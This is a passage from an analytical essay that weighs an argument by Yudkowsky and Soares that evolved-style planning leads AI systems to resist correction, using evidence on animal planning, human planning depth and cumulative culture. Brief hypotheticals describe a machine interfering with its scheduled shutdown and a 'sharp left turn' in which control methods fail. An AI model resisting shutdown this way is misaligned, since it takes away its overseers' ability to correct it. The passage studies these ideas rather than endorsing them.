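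Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree and don't claim that humans are universal. They accept that people can't match the best chess programs, at least within the time limits of a game. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could also learn chess and Atari video games, but they couldn't fetch milk from a shop. They were still more general than the chess program Deep Blue. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn, not by how much it already knows.

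This is close to what LeCun and his co-authors recommend. They want researchers to measure AI by how quickly it learns new skills, and they think world models, which make planning possible, are a promising way to get there. They also expect specialists to outperform generalists at any given task, so they want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. They disagree with Yudkowsky about what people should build, but that isn't a reason to think that planning with a world model works only on the tasks that produced it.

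The argument therefore requires a planner that can learn about domains outside its training and act effectively in them, as humans can. The planner doesn't need universal intelligence, or even the best performance at any one thing. For the conclusion about resisting correction, those domains must also include the machine's operators. A chess program on a phone can beat Carlsen in every game they play, but it can't represent the possibility that he could work out how to switch off the phone.

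## Why natural selection builds animals that plan

The argument's third premise is that a process without foresight tends to produce planning because planning handles hard, varied tasks efficiently. If this is right, some other animals should plan too, and planning should help most in environments too varied for fixed responses.

### From thermostats to beavers

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the mechanism through a series of examples in *The Road to Wanting*, another page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is a thermostat that turns on the heater below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. It keeps the house at about the same temperature in many kinds of weather, so it behaves slightly as if it wanted that temperature. But it makes no predictions. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely, however hot the house gets.

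The next example is the digger wasp. A female kills a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check for problems, then comes out and drags the cricket in. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times.

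When Fabre tried the same trick on another colony of the same species, a wasp put up with two or three repetitions and then dragged the cricket straight inside. The version of the story that spread among computer scientists leaves this out. Yudkowsky and Soares include it and are unsure how to interpret it. The wasp may have learned that her routine was failing, or she may have had slightly more flexible reflexes, such as a rule for skipping a step after repeated trouble. Nobody can tell which from watching her, and a large difference in intelligence between two colonies of one species would be strange.

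Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a beaver can plan much more flexibly than a spider. It may see a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work, and may picture what adding twigs in a particular place would do. If the first twigs are rotten and break, it could look for twigs of a different colour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are speculating and aren't beaver experts. They base the suggestion mostly on brain size, since a spider has perhaps fifty thousand neurons for everything it does and a beaver has far more.

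The examples are meant to show that flexibility comes in degrees and that even small amounts are useful. This matters because natural selection can't favor half a planner just because a whole one would be useful later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if flexibility brought no benefit until it reached the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy. That is a good reason to think a mouse's extra neurons are useful to it, but a weaker reason to think they are used for planning, because they could instead support sharper senses or more habits.

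### Twenty places and a closed road

Counting makes the case for planning clearer. Suppose the town where Alice and Beth live has 20 places, laid out in four rows of five, with 31 roads joining neighbouring places. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of a start and a destination, so Alice must memorize 380 routes to drive from any place to any other. The shortest routes average three roads each, so she has 1,140 steps to remember.

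Beth needs to know 31 roads and how to search them. She can mark every place one road away, then every place two roads away, and so on until she marks her destination. If the town grows to 40 places, in five rows of eight, Alice needs 1,560 routes, while Beth needs 67 roads.

Then the council closes a road. On average, about 37 of Alice's routes use it, and she has to replace each one. If she learns only from experience, she won't discover that a route is blocked until she drives it. Beth crosses out one line on her map, and all her later searches avoid that road. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) uses a blocked road to make the same point about brains. An animal that plans can avoid a route once it learns the route is closed, while an animal that relies on habit has to run into the obstacle first.

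The same arithmetic shows when planning isn't worth it. If Alice only ever makes ten trips, she has about 30 steps to remember, roughly the same as the number of roads Beth remembers, and Alice never has to search for a route. If the council never closes a road, Beth gains nothing from being able to find a way around a closure.

Planning also takes time, and it takes longer the further ahead an animal looks. An animal that can move in four directions has 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, and about 268 million sequences of fourteen. A habit takes the same time to carry out however distant the reward is. Even a short search may be too slow for a fish, because water blocks so much light that most of what the fish can see is already within striking range. Fish have a fast escape circuit called the Mauthner pathway, and *A short natural history of mental time travels* says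 their way of life favours reaction over contemplation.

Brains also use a lot of energy. An animal that grows more brain tissue in order to plan has to gain enough food or safety from its better decisions to outweigh the energy that tissue uses. The third premise is therefore plausible only under certain conditions. Natural selection should produce planners where an animal faces many different situations that keep changing, and has enough time and energy to think about them.

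### Telling a plan from a habit

A rat that runs straight to its food may be following a mental map or repeating a series of turns. In the early twentieth century, many psychologists favoured the explanation that it was repeating turns. Edward Thorndike had proposed that a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response, without the animal learning what the response leads to. Edward Tolman argued instead that animals do learn what their actions lead to, and that they build "cognitive maps".

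A maze shaped like a plus sign can show whether a rat has learned a turn or a location. The rat starts in the south arm and learns to turn right to reach food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. The rat will turn right again, into the west arm, if it learned the turn, and left, into the east arm, if it learned the location. According to the review *Place vs. Response Learning*, psychologists have traditionally treated the learned turn as a habit and the learned location as evidence of a mental map.

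Tolman's most famous evidence came from the "sunburst" maze of 1946. His rats learned a roundabout path to food. When he blocked it and opened a fan of new paths, the rats most often chose one that led almost straight toward the food. Textbooks usually leave out the later results. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, reports that these were much less clear-cut and that some researchers have proposed abandoning the idea that mammals form such maps. A rat could also pass the sunburst test by walking toward a landmark near the food.

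A cleaner test, called outcome devaluation, changes how much an animal wants the food without changing the route to it. In 1981 the Cambridge psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the lever food and the others ill after eating the free food, so that each group came to dislike one of them. Both groups had been ill, but only the rats that disliked the lever food had a reason to stop pressing. During the test the lever produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. The rats that disliked the lever food pressed less than the others.

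These rats had never felt ill after pressing the lever. They had learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad, and they had to combine the two facts to press less. That is a very short plan, but it has the same structure as Beth's when she changes her destination.

The result depends on how much training the rats get. Drummond and Niv describe typical experiments in which rats train for either 4 or 15 daily sessions. Rats trained for 4 sessions press much less for food they no longer want, while rats trained for 15 keep pressing.

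Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with reinforcement learning theory, which describes how a learner can find rewarding behaviour from experience. They proposed that brains use two methods side by side. A *model-free* method stores, for each action in each situation, an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow. A *model-based* method stores what each action leads to and plans by using this knowledge to work out an action's value when it is needed.

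Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray, where it finds a pellet worth 1. After each action, a model-free learner updates the stored value *Q* by the rule

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* + *Q*′ − *Q*),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *Q*′ is the stored value of the next action and α is the speed of learning, here 0.5. Both values start at 0. On the first trial the lever stays at 0, because the tray isn't worth anything yet, and the tray rises to 0.5. On the second trial the lever rises to 0.25 and the tray to 0.75. On the third the lever reaches 0.5. Value spreads backward from the food one step at a time, so a long sequence of actions takes many trials to learn.

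If pellets eaten in another cage now make the rat ill, the lever's stored value is still 0.5. That number contains no information about pellets, so the rat must press the lever and find the pellet unrewarding before the value falls. A model-based learner has stored that the lever leads to a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. When it lowers the pellet's value to 0, it can infer that pressing the lever is worth nothing.

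Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain follows whichever method gives the less uncertain answer. A planner makes better use of a little experience, because each new fact can affect the value of every action at once, but every step of the search adds some error. The model-free method needs a lot of experience, but then gives an answer without any calculation. When Daw and colleagues simulated a learner with both methods, planning controlled lever pressing at first and habit controlled it later. Planning continued to control putting the head into the tray, which is only one step from the food.

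Rats can even switch methods partway through a task. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. Once they were full, the rats still pressed the lever but pulled the chain much less. Damage to different parts of the brain also affects the two methods separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, stay sensitive to the food's value even after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, are insensitive to it even after short training.

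The evidence that training turns plans into habits is weaker than the evidence that rats plan. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies have found that actions don't become habits even after extensive training. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them. Some apparent habits may be measurement errors. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that if an experimenter doesn't reduce the value of a reward enough, a person who still wants it will seem to act out of habit.

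One of the exceptions fits the third premise well. When rats choose between two actions that lead to two different foods, they stay sensitive to the value of the food even after long training. Daw and colleagues argue that learners with more actions to choose from get less experience with each one, so their habits take longer to become reliable. This is learning within a lifetime, not natural selection, but it suggests that the variety of the training affects whether a learner plans, and that long training on one unchanging task may lead it to rely on habit instead.

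### A simulated chase

Lever-press experiments show that an animal can plan, but not how planning benefits it. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal that has to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunts it. Before each move, the planning version of the prey simulates up to 5,000 possible future states, enough to look about six moves ahead, although safety is at least fourteen moves away. The habit version chooses from paths that worked before, favouring the more successful ones, and follows its chosen path to the end.

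In open grids, which stand for open water, prey that planned and prey that relied on habit survived about equally often. Seeing farther helped prey survive, but habit was enough because the best strategy was nearly always to keep to the edges. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles and measured the clutter on a scale where 0 is an empty grid. Planning did significantly better than habit from 0.4 to 0.6, but only about as well from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9. The grids in the middle range had open areas next to patches of cover, where the prey could hide, double back or lure the predator the wrong way, and the right move depended on where the predator was.

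The advantage of planning also depended on seeing far ahead. When Mugan and MacIver let the prey see only one, three or five cells ahead in the most varied grids, planners did no better than habit users with unlimited sight. Vertebrates' visual range increased about a hundredfold when they moved onto land some 380 million years ago. Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with measurements of real habitats and found that planning had a clear advantage only in grids that resembled land, especially patchy landscapes like savannas. The Okavango Delta in Botswana, which researchers consider similar to the habitats of early human ancestors, is in the range that favours planning.

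Even in these landscapes, the prey didn't need to plan all the time. A version that followed habits in enclosed areas and planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected areas survived about as often as one that always planned.

The simulation may overstate how much planning helps in nature. The prey has a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator behaves, and the simulation ignores the energy its brain would need to use them. The prey that acts on habit is also easy to beat, because it keeps to its chosen path even if the predator is standing on it. A real animal could instead learn to react to the predator without predicting anything, for example by keeping the nearest bush between them. Mugan and MacIver didn't test prey like that. Their result is good evidence that planning beats blindly following a route when the situation keeps changing, but planning might have a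 smaller advantage over good learned reactions.

### Apes, ravens and the associative objection

A rat at a lever plans for the next few seconds, and Mulcahy and Call tested whether apes can plan for the next day in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). Scientific American reported that they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room. An hour later the ape returned, and it could get the fruit if it had brought back the right tool. Apes did this more often than chance, and they also did it after a 14-hour delay. Since bonobos and orangutans are distant relatives among the great apes, Mulcahy and Call concluded that the precursors of this skill evolved more than 14 million years ago.

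An ape might carry a tool around because it likes the tool. To test this, Mulcahy and Call ran a version of their experiment in which using the tool no longer brought the reward. Two apes never brought the tool back and two others seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran similar experiments on ravens, whose last common ancestor with apes lived as much as 320 million years ago. The ravens learned to open a puzzle box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap with a human for food. Later, with neither the box nor the trade available, they chose between the useful object and three useless ones, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. After a 15-minute delay, they succeeded in 86 percent of trials with the stone and 78 percent with the bottle cap, Science 2.0 reported.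 They also planned over a 17-hour delay. Wild ravens hide food, which could reflect a specialized instinct, but they don't use tools or barter.

Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, wrote that the report doesn't demonstrate planning in ravens. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, reproduced both sets of results with a simulated animal that can't imagine the future.

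Lind's animal learns much like the model-free rat, but it also learns to value objects. If a bottle cap regularly comes before food, the cap becomes rewarding in itself, as a click does for a dog whose trainer always follows it with a treat. The large food reward is worth 6 and the small one 2, and each experience moves a value one fifth of the way toward the value of what followed. The real ravens had 35 training trials with the cap. If all of these end in food, the cap's value in the model climbs to almost 6, so the simulated raven takes the cap over three useless objects and even over the small piece of food.

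The model also explains why the ravens did better than the apes. The ravens had more training and had already handled the useless objects without reward. The model fit Mulcahy and Call's control test worst, with Lind's simulated apes bringing the tool back more often than the real ones did. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the difference. He also considers the test's result hard to interpret, because the tool's connection to the reward was less clear and two of the four apes never attempted the problem.

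This is a serious objection to both experiments. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated animals meet that definition without predicting anything. The definition used here excludes them because it requires an animal to model the world and compare predicted outcomes.

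Lind's wider claim that AI has vindicated associative learning is less persuasive. One of his examples is AlphaZero, which beats humans at chess, shogi and Go, but AlphaZero plans by combining learned values with a search through future moves.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports partial evidence of planning. Crows first watched an experimenter set up one of several pieces of apparatus and later chose a tool for it. Three of the four crows changed their choice according to which apparatus they had seen, which a fixed attraction to one object can't explain. However, a crow might still have learned a separate attraction for each apparatus, and only four of the nine birds passed the initial training.

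The strongest evidence for animal planning comes from simpler tasks. The devaluation test avoids Lind's objection because the rats get no reward during the test and nothing has lowered the value of the lever itself. There is also evidence from the hippocampus, which contains neurons that are active when a rat is in a particular place. Mugan and MacIver describe work by Johnson and Redish in which a rat paused at a fork in a maze and the place represented by these neurons moved ahead of the animal, as though the rat were trying out a path. This is what a search through a map would look like, though it doesn't prove that the rat compared the options.

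### What was new in humans

If rats can plan, human ancestors could already plan long before they made handaxes. This supports the third premise, since it suggests that planning is useful to animals that live very differently from humans. But it also changes how human evolution bears on machines, because selection for toolmaking extended a brain that could already predict and compare outcomes, rather than turning an animal that had only reflexes into a planner.

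Rats, like Deep Blue, plan without being general. A rat's world model is good enough to find food, but a rat could not learn chemistry. Humans evolved to model a much wider range of things and to plan much further ahead. The apes and ravens prepared for something 14 or 17 hours away, and even that may not have been planning, whereas the Apollo programme took eight years to reach the Moon. Anyone arguing that machines will become general planners therefore needs to explain why their world models would cover so much, because the usefulness of planning explains only why machines would use those models to choose actions.

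### How far ahead people look

Humans don't achieve this by searching very deeply. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 12 quadrillion positions. They built a computer model that gives each position a quick score, searches ahead from the best-looking moves and sometimes overlooks things, and they adjusted it to match a particular person's choices. The model matched people best when it looked four to six moves ahead.

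In one experiment, 30 people played the game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

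Players probably look fewer than four to six moves ahead. That estimate is higher than what players report and what some earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and the estimate fell when the researchers made the model stop sooner. The later moves in a plan are also vaguer than the early ones. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* suggests that people rely on quick and even shallower simulations in games they have never played.

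People can still plan years ahead because a step in a plan can be any size. A move in four-in-a-row takes seconds and an engineering degree takes years, but each can be a single step in a plan. The student can work out the smaller steps when the time comes. Humans' advantage over rats may come more from thinking in such large steps than from planning a larger number of them.

Another limit is how people value outcomes. "Humans devalue things that take place in the future," Osvath told National Geographic for *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017). Someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year treats a benefit worth 100 in thirty years as worth about 23 today. This discounting doesn't depend on how well the person predicts, so a smoker may predict lung disease quite accurately and still light another cigarette.

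A machine needn't have the same discount rate, and its rate would affect how it behaved toward its operators. Suppose the theorem-proving machine that faces a shutdown in May halved the value of a theorem for each day it had to wait. It would have almost no reason to take precautions against the shutdown in January, but it would still have a reason to interfere with the shutdown on the day.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people often do better without elaborate predictions. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that he keeps seeing it at the same angle. Gigerenzer thinks people have many such rules, each suited to certain situations. This resembles Hanson's picture of the mind as a large set of tools.

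Simple rules can also beat planning when the planner's model is poor. If each step of a prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right, a six-step prediction has only a 53 percent chance of being entirely right. A rule that uses little of the available information avoids these accumulated errors and takes almost no time to apply.

A simple rule works only where the surroundings suit it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes an experiment in which people traced a path on their phones to collect gems from a grid without passing through any point twice. In some puzzles, always going to the nearest gem was enough. In others, that rule led to a dead end, and the player had to plan between two and eight gems ahead. Someone who knew only the nearest-gem rule would do well until one of these puzzles came up, and would notice the problem only after getting stuck.

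## Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

The usefulness of planning doesn't explain why human world models cover so much more than a rat's. Hanson argued that this is because people inherit most of what they know from earlier generations. An engineer who designs a bridge uses steel, calculus and safety rules that thousands of people worked out before she was born. Anthropologists call this *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented the whole.

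If culture is responsible for most of what humans can do, the argument's second premise attributes the work of many generations to one evolved brain. Natural selection would have produced something closer to an ape that is very good at learning from other apes. The Moon landings would then be better evidence of what accumulated knowledge makes possible than of what a blind optimizer can build into a single mind.

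### Stranded explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men eventually died. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the same area for generations, knew how to build houses from snow, sew caribou skins into warm clothing and find the holes where seals come up to breathe. Half a century later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and then completed the route.

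Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson use cases like this to argue that humans can live in so many places mainly because they learn from one another. Franklin's men had ordinary human brains and a very strong reason to work out how to survive. If general intelligence were enough to live off unfamiliar land, they should have been able to figure out what Netsilik children learn as they grow up. Boyd accepts that intelligence matters for human adaptation but thinks it isn't enough.

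In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then made their own, but they left out some of the traditional preparation and grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha couldn't have known this, since nobody had discovered vitamins yet, but their way of preparing the plant made it much safer.

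These stories are good evidence that a planner needs a lot of information. Beth would also get lost in a strange town without a map, however good she was at searching maps. The stories are weaker evidence about how much intelligence contributes. Franklin's crew was probably too large for the surrounding land to feed, and it had only a few years to discover what the Netsilik had learned over centuries. Growing up in a Netsilik camp also wouldn't have been enough for a chimpanzee to learn to sew caribou skins.

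### Young children and apes

One way to separate intelligence from culture is to test people before they have absorbed much culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but couldn't read or do arithmetic. They should have done better than the apes on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on social tasks if humans evolved a special ability to learn from others.

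The tests took each participant three to five hours. In the physical tasks, participants compared quantities, chose between tools, and followed a hidden reward as containers changed places. In the social tasks, they copied a solution an experimenter had demonstrated, used hints to find a reward, and worked out what someone was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
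|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

Chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks overall and did much better with the stick. The children scored about twice as high on the social tasks, and the largest difference was in copying. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human adults have so many unusual abilities because young children are specialized for learning what the people around them know.

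They also suggested that humans may instead have evolved a general ability to reason about causes they can't see, and that social skill may be one use of it. The children did better than the apes on the physical tasks that required them to judge a cause before acting, such as working out from a noise where the reward was, and other people's beliefs and intentions are hidden causes too. This interpretation would support Yudkowsky's argument much better, because a model of hidden causes is a large part of what a planner needs.

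The equal scores on physical tasks are also hard to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the experiment compared toddlers with much more mature animals. The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect a difference between chimpanzees and young humans, since monkeys and ravens do about as well on them as chimpanzees. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the same battery had results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens.

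Even if the conclusion is right, biology still has to explain why children are better than apes at copying, since apes that grow up around people don't acquire this advantage. MacLean (2016) distinguishes the question of how humans became so cultural from the question of how culture has affected what they collectively know.

### A wheel that nobody understood

The most radical cultural explanations claim that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested this claim with a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12<sup>4</sup> = 20,736 possible wheels. The aim was to get the wheel to the bottom as fast as possible.

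French university students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next one in the chain saw the last two wheels and their speeds. The students earned more if they and their successors did well. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of several pairs would win a race.

A wheel goes faster if its weights are near the axle, which makes it easier to spin, and placing them off balance can give it a better start. The first students in the chains finished with wheels that took about 29 seconds on average. By the fifth student the time was about 25 seconds, close to the best possible time of about 23. But scores on the test of understanding hardly changed, going from 4.60 for the first students to 4.47 for the last.

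In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next student. This didn't make the wheels improve faster, because most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two factors tended to explore that factor and learn less about the other. Derex and his colleagues concluded that archaeologists should be cautious about treating a complex tool as evidence that its makers were good at reasoning or planning. Their result challenges Pinker's view that foragers invented traps and poisons by reasoning about causes.

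The psychologist François Osiurak disagrees. He thinks cumulative culture depends on *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how physical objects will affect each other. In 2021 he and his colleagues partly repeated the experiment, and this time people's understanding increased as the device improved.

The original results also show signs of reasoning. Each chain tried only 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels, and the students didn't choose them at random. They mostly kept the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or toward the upper right, where it helps the wheel to start. Derex and his colleagues said such intuitions had certainly sped up progress, though they couldn't tell whether they came from a built-in sense of physics, experience with similar objects or schooling. A student who expects a weight at the upper right to help is making a prediction, even if she doesn't understand the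 physics. The experiment therefore shows that people with a poor world model can improve a device, but not that people with no world model can.

### How many people a skill needs

If human achievement depends heavily on accumulated culture, people with the same brains should achieve more when they have more people to learn from. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used this idea to explain why the Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People had walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, but rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

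The Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their technology. At a site called Rocky Cape there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen 3,000 years later. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. Fish bones also disappear from the record, and European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. (One archaeologist thinks the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished.)

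Henrich's model assumes that every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most of them do worse than their teacher, by an amount α that is larger for skills that are harder to copy. But learners vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally someone makes a lucky mistake or has a good idea and ends up better than the teacher. A large population has more learners and so more chances of this. With *N* learners, the average change in the best person's skill per generation is

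β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α,

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the bell-like curve Henrich used for the learners' results.

Suppose the best netmaker has a skill of 50, α is 6 and β is 1. A typical learner reaches 44. Among 1,000 learners, the best will reach about 51.5 on average, so the nets improve. Among 100 learners, the best will reach only about 49.2, and the next generation has a worse teacher to copy. After ten generations, the large population's best netmaker has a skill of about 65 and the small one's about 42. Skill holds steady at a population of about 227. If making a simple club has an α of 3, however, 100 people are enough for clubmaking skill to keep improving.

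A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while its easy ones survive or improve, without any change in anyone's brain. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared. *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, a tutorial on the model, uses fishhook making as an example. When one of many makers dies or forgets the technique, others can carry it on, but if there are only a few makers, it can easily vanish, and people are unlikely to invent it again.

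Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to nearly every part of this. They first dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. If so, a brilliant netmaker improves only her own children's nets, and simulations of such learning show no link between skill and population size. People can also make up for losing a good teacher by practising more.

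The Tasmanian evidence is also disputed. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, so the model would have predicted the loss of those first.

Vaesen and colleagues also looked at eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found the link that Henrich's model predicts. Four others found that only environmental risk mattered. *Expanding the causal menu* describes the same pattern in surveys of hunter-gatherers, where risk predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

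Farmers and herders may differ from foragers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. The relevant population is also hard to count, because the *N* in Henrich's model is the number of people who learn from each other. A band of foragers that meets its neighbours every summer may have an *N* much larger than the band itself.

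The link with population size is therefore doubtful, at least for foragers. This doesn't undermine the wider claim about culture, because everyone in the dispute accepts that Tasmanians learned to make canoes from other people. But if risk is the better predictor, people may build complicated tools mainly where they need them, as reasonably good planners would.

### Culture against genes

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, uses the speed of culture to argue that humans advanced suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. Pope was disputing the "sharp left turn", a prediction some people had drawn from human evolution that an AI's abilities will suddenly become far more general and the methods that kept it under control will stop working.

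Pope says that in other animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes them slightly each time. Humans can also pass on part of what they have learned. Pope assumes, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one in 10,000 of the brain's updates, about 120,000 survive, which makes culture roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

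The calculation treats a single brain update as worth as much as a whole generation of selection. Pope thinks this underestimates the brain, which is probably a better learner. But selection changes the frequency of many genes at once, so it isn't obvious that one generation should count as one update. The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess too, and it may be too high. Other people already know nearly everything a child learns, such as how to walk and talk. Learning it takes a great many updates and adds nothing to what humanity knows.

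Still, the conclusion can hold despite a large error. If only one update in 10 million adds something lasting, culture is about 120 times faster than genes. The advantage disappears only if the share is close to one in a billion. History also supports Pope here, since human brains have changed little in the last 100,000 years, while human technology has gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

Pope concludes that humans became so general because each generation gave the next a broader and better set of "training data", not because of a small change in brain architecture. He argues that AI developers can't make a comparable gain, because they don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every one they keep. Most of their computing power already goes into training one large model. Starting each new model from scratch wastes little, because each leading model uses much more computing power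 than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier ones together used about 11 percent as much as the newest.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, thinks this account of evolutionary history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on information without genes in many ways. For example, young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as evidence that monkeys already have a good deal of machinery for imitation. If passing on more learning was such an easy way to gain an advantage, he finds it strange that it didn't evolve much sooner.

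Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed first and made learning from others more worthwhile. In one of his imaginary examples, anyone who exactly repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 percent. Human ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits long before anyone found the right string. Once someone found it, the change would have been sudden, even though nobody had become better at learning from others.

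He also warns against reasoning backward from modern children. Humans have lived with culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, and natural selection has been adapting them to it throughout. Children today absorb knowledge much better than chimpanzees do, but that doesn't show that this ability started the process, just as a chihuahua's friendliness doesn't show why people first domesticated wolves.

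Kulveit's examples of inheritance without genes only weakly resemble human culture. A young beaver that inherits a dam gets a pond, but not a better way to build dams. A monkey that imitates a movement doesn't learn why the movement works, or what to do when it fails. Speech can convey both, and can also describe things that neither speaker can see. Pope's claim that animals lose everything they learn is too strong, but most of his argument would still hold if he claimed instead that they rarely build on it.

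### The inventors

A defender of the original argument can accept nearly all of this and still ask why chimpanzees have little or no cumulative culture. Chimpanzees learn from each other, and different groups have different customs, but access to human culture has not helped them much. Humans evolved some ability that lets a child whose ancestors gathered roots learn chemistry, even though natural selection never favored anyone for learning chemistry. Even if culture supplies nearly all the content, the learner that absorbs it and plans with it is general.

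Someone also had to invent what people passed on. Accumulating lucky changes explains a bow or a way of cooking nardoo well, but it explains Apollo poorly. The students with the wheel could find out in half a minute whether a change had worked, while NASA couldn't fly a thousand slightly different missions and copy the ones that succeeded. Its engineers inherited Newton's laws and a great deal of practical knowledge, and they tested the parts and rehearsed most of the flight. But the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, which required them to predict the results of actions that nobody had taken before.

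General reasoning and cumulative culture also seem to have appeared at around the same time, probably not by coincidence. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a learner can't copy a technique just by repeating the teacher's movements, because she needs to know which movements matter and what they are for. She has to guess what the teacher is trying to do, which takes the same creativity as having a new idea. If Deutsch is right, selection for faithful copying could have produced people able to break with tradition.

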